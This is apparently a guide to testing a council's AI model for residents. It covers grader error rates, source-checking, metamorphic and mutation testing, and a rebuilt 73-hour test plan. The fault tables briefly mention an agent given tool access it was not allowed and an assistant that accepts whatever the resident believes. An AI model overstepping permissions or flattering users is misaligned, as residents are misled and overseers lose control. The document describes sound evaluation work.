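Suppose a grader fails 80% of wrong replies (s = 0.80) and 5% of good ones (f = 0.05). If it fails 8% of all replies, the true failure rate is 4%, and 60% of the replies it failed were good. To find s and f, staff have to mark a sample by hand, and the sample needs plenty of wrong replies. A random sample of 100 would contain only about four, far too few to estimate s. *LLJ Cards* (2026) recommends publishing where a grader's criteria come from and how they were validated. It would be useful to publish s and f alongside this information.

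### Checking claims against a source

Grading is easier when the grader only has to compare a reply with a document. The grader splits the reply into separate claims, looks for a passage about each one, and labels the claim as supported, contradicted or not mentioned. Suppose the assistant replies, "Transfer your permit to your new address. This is free, and the permit will then last another year." The council's passage on moving supports the first claim, doesn't mention a charge, and contradicts the last claim, because the original expiry date still applies.

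This check is good at finding invented details but can't find omissions. The documents fully support "Transfer your permit to your new address", although that reply leaves out the Friday deadline. The check also passes a reply that repeats an out-of-date page. A grader can make mistakes at both steps, by splitting a sentence badly or picking the wrong passage. Goldfarb and colleagues say that, for this kind of reason, factual accuracy is harder to grade automatically than source quality or neutrality, and they had not yet validated a grader for it.

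### Comparing two replies when neither answer is known

A tester can sometimes tell that one of two replies must be wrong without knowing the right answer to either question. T. Y. Chen, S. C. Cheung and S. M. Yiu proposed a way to do this, called metamorphic testing, in 1998. The tester changes an input in a known way and states how the output must change, or that it must stay the same.

Suppose two households are identical except that one earns £18,000 a year and the other £20,000. Nobody has to calculate either household's council tax reduction to know that the poorer one shouldn't get less. If r(x) is the reduction that the assistant quotes for income x, then

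x₁ < x₂ implies r(x₁) ≥ r(x₂)

If the assistant quotes £300 for the poorer household and £400 for the richer one, at least one reply is wrong.

*From Untestable to Testable* (2026) points out that one relation can check any number of pairs. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, ran about 560,000 tests on three models with only 36 relations. But passing proves little by itself, since an assistant that quotes £300 to everyone never breaks this relation. The relation must also be true. If a household lost the reduction when its income was low enough to qualify for some other benefit, the council would be testing against a false rule.

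If an assistant answers from documents, the tester can change the documents instead of the question. *When Knowledge Changes* (2026) did this with five datasets and found that replies broke the expected relation in 4.9–10.2% of tests. In one case, a system correctly answered that a runner had struggled with a minor ankle sprain during marathon training. After the researchers moved the points at which the software cuts documents into passages, without changing any words, the system answered that she had struggled to combine training with a full-time job. Typing errors and format changes caused fewer problems.

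A language model decided whether the replies broke the relation, and each human annotator agreed with it 93–95% of the time. As with tests of wording, a council using this method should also rerun some questions unchanged.

The council could also change a fact, such as replacing £60 with £73 in a test copy of the fees page. The assistant should then quote £73. *When Knowledge Changes* describes a similar test in which researchers added contradictory information about a yoga studio's new classes, and the system repeated its old answer word for word. Replacing the old fact is a clearer test than adding a conflicting one, because an assistant that finds both could reasonably mention either.

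### What goes into the set

Goldfarb and colleagues draw their questions from three sources. Real questions come from forums and social media and keep almost all of their messy wording. Experts write questions about situations that ordinary users rarely mention. Synthetic questions fill the remaining gaps and provide matched pairs, such as the same question asked from the political left and right. Forum AI classifies each question by subject, type of request and complexity to find missing combinations.

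The target in the paper's design is to keep about 65% of the questions the same from one round to the next, so that rounds are comparable, and to replace the rest as the subject changes. The core set is fixed before each run and isn't published, so that developers can't tune their models to it. The paper's experiments test the graders, not this design, so the mixture of sources and the 65% figure are professional advice, though sensible. A score averaged over the mixture also doesn't measure how often an assistant fails in real use.

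Other recommendations have more direct support. Experiments support using question writers who haven't seen the source documents. In the earlier comparison of two search systems, which system won depended on where the questions came from, though whether the writers had seen the answer was probably not the only reason. Good experimental evidence also supports including questions with no answer. For example, the models Handler and colleagues tested often picked a wrong option when no right one was available, a failure that can't show up if every question has an answer.

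The case for hiding some questions rests more on reasoning. A team can't tune its assistant to questions it has never seen, just as the makers of DES devices couldn't store the answers to the Bureau's random tests. It is less certain how much hiding questions helps in practice, since the careful reanalysis of arithmetic tests found clear signs of memorising in only two models. The case for adding incidents from real use also rests mostly on advice, from Anthropic among others. The main reason for adding them is that a fault that has happened once can happen again.

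### Breaking the assistant on purpose

A team can find out whether its test detects faults by deliberately adding faults to the system being tested. Software engineers call this mutation testing. They make many copies of a program, each with one small fault, and run the same tests on all of them. The mutation score is the share of faulty copies that the tests distinguish from the original.

Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026), in *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows*, applied mutation testing to systems in which several AI agents divide up the work. In one customer-service system, the first agent passes requests either to an agent that answers common questions or to a booking agent, the only one allowed to change seats. The researchers broke this system in 35 ways, for example by cutting the link to the question-answering agent, making a tool return errors, or giving an agent access to a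 tool it shouldn't have.

Researchers made 1,084 broken versions of ten systems. Because the agents' behaviour varies, they ran each test three times and took the majority result, which required 29,601 runs in total. The best of three ordinary sets of tests detected 71.7% of the faults when the researchers looked for changes in how the agents worked together, but only 55.9% when they looked for forbidden uses of tools. Tests that only check whether a task succeeds can easily miss such faults, since an agent with too much access may still complete every ordinary request.

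A fourth set, with a test for every agent, link, permission and restriction, detected every fault. This isn't surprising, because the researchers broke the same parts the set was designed to cover. The ordinary sets did worst on deleted restrictions, detecting 19–28% of them. In this experiment, deleting a restriction didn't by itself let the agent use the tool, so those misses were less dangerous than they sound.

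Kahani and Bagherzadeh cite evidence that, in conventional software, a test set's mutation score correlates with its ability to find real faults. It is not yet known whether this holds for AI assistants, because a language model can fail in ways that nobody would think to insert.

Damaging a good reply tests the marking, much as breaking the assistant tests the questions. *Mubric* (2026) lists 201 ways to damage a reply, based on defects in real replies, and uses the damaged replies to develop better criteria. The most common type of damage, with 34 variants, is leaving something out. Others include breaking the logic and inventing facts. The council's staff could take a good reply to the moving question, delete the warning about Friday and give it to the grader. If it still passes, the criteria or the grader need work. Damaged replies also provide the examples of wrong replies needed to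 estimate s, although real mistakes may be harder to spot.

### The council's test rebuilt

The council can now replace its 50-question test with one that a bad assistant could fail. The hours below are rough estimates of staff time for one round.

| Part | Size | What it can show | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original FAQ questions | 50 questions | Whether a change has broken something basic | 1 |
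| Residents' own questions, picked at random | 60 questions | Roughly how often the assistant fails in ordinary use | 20 |
| Questions that the documents don't answer | 20 questions | Whether it admits that it doesn't know | 4 |
| Related pairs | 200 pairs from 10 relations | Whether its replies contradict each other | 8 |
| High-risk questions | 15 questions, 10 runs each | Whether it makes serious mistakes on these subjects | 8 |
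| Situations given to residents | 20 conversations | Whether people know what to do afterwards | 20 |
| Broken versions of the assistant | 8 versions | Whether the other parts would notice a fault | 12 |

The total is 73 hours, or about two weeks' work for one person. The original test took an afternoon.

Residents' own questions are the most important part of the test set because they are the only random sample. Before launch, they have to come from emails and records of phone calls, and afterwards from conversations with the assistant. Staff from the relevant offices write the criteria and mark the replies by hand, which takes about 20 minutes per question. If the assistant passes all 60 questions, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 4.9%. The faulty assistant from the second section, which failed on 6.7% of residents' questions, would have a 98% chance of getting at least one of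 the 60 wrong.

Another department keeps these 60 questions hidden from the developers, who practise on others from the same emails. Hiding only 20 of the 60 would save work, but passing all 20 can't rule out failure rates up to 14%. For the next round, the council could follow Forum AI's proportion by keeping 39 of the 60 and drawing 21 new ones. If the developers see a question because the assistant failed it, that question has to move to their practice set.

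The questions without answers include some that the documents never covered and some whose passages staff have temporarily removed. Staff can mark these quickly, because the assistant should say that it can't find the answer and tell the resident whom to contact. The related pairs include the two incomes, the changed fee and the same question in Polish. They also take little staff time, because a program makes them and staff read only the contradictions.

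The high-risk questions cover homelessness, threats of self-harm, requests for someone else's personal records, and false beliefs, such as those about permit fee refunds. An automated search or a system that suggests difficult examples could help staff write them. Following Notre Dame, the council blocks the launch if any reply is harmful. Ten good replies to the same question don't show that the assistant handles it safely, because its failure rate could still be as high as 26%. If that rate is too high for the question about homelessness, the council should test it many more times or have the assistant pass such questions straight to a person.

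For the conversations, ten residents each get two situations, talk to the assistant, and then explain what they would do. Twenty conversations are too few to measure the failure rate precisely. But if six residents read a correct reply about transferring a permit and still think they don't need to renew it, the council knows it has to rewrite something.

The broken versions show how much the original test missed:

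| Fault put into the assistant | Would the FAQ questions detect it? | Part that should detect it |
|---|---|---|
| The search can't find any parking pages | Yes | FAQ questions |
| The search returns one passage instead of five | Probably not, since one page usually answers each question | Residents' own questions |
| The instruction to admit ignorance is missing | No, since every question has an answer | Questions without answers |
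| The assistant accepts whatever the resident believes | No, since no question contains a false belief | High-risk questions |
| The assistant ignores changes to the documents | No, since the documents stay the same | Related pairs |

Marking eight full sets of replies by hand would take too long, so a model grader marks them after staff have compared its marks with their own on the 60 questions. Staff also run the unbroken assistant again, because a test that fails every version detects every fault but doesn't distinguish a good assistant from a bad one.

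Staff score each part separately, because one overall score would let 50 easy FAQ questions hide failures elsewhere. They also record the cause of every failure, as Notre Dame recommends, because the parking office has to add missing pages, while the developers have to correct bad instructions. After launch, staff add incidents to a separate list and run it whenever the model, the instructions or the documents change. They shouldn't add incidents to the 60 random questions, because a sample with known failures added no longer estimates how often the assistant fails.
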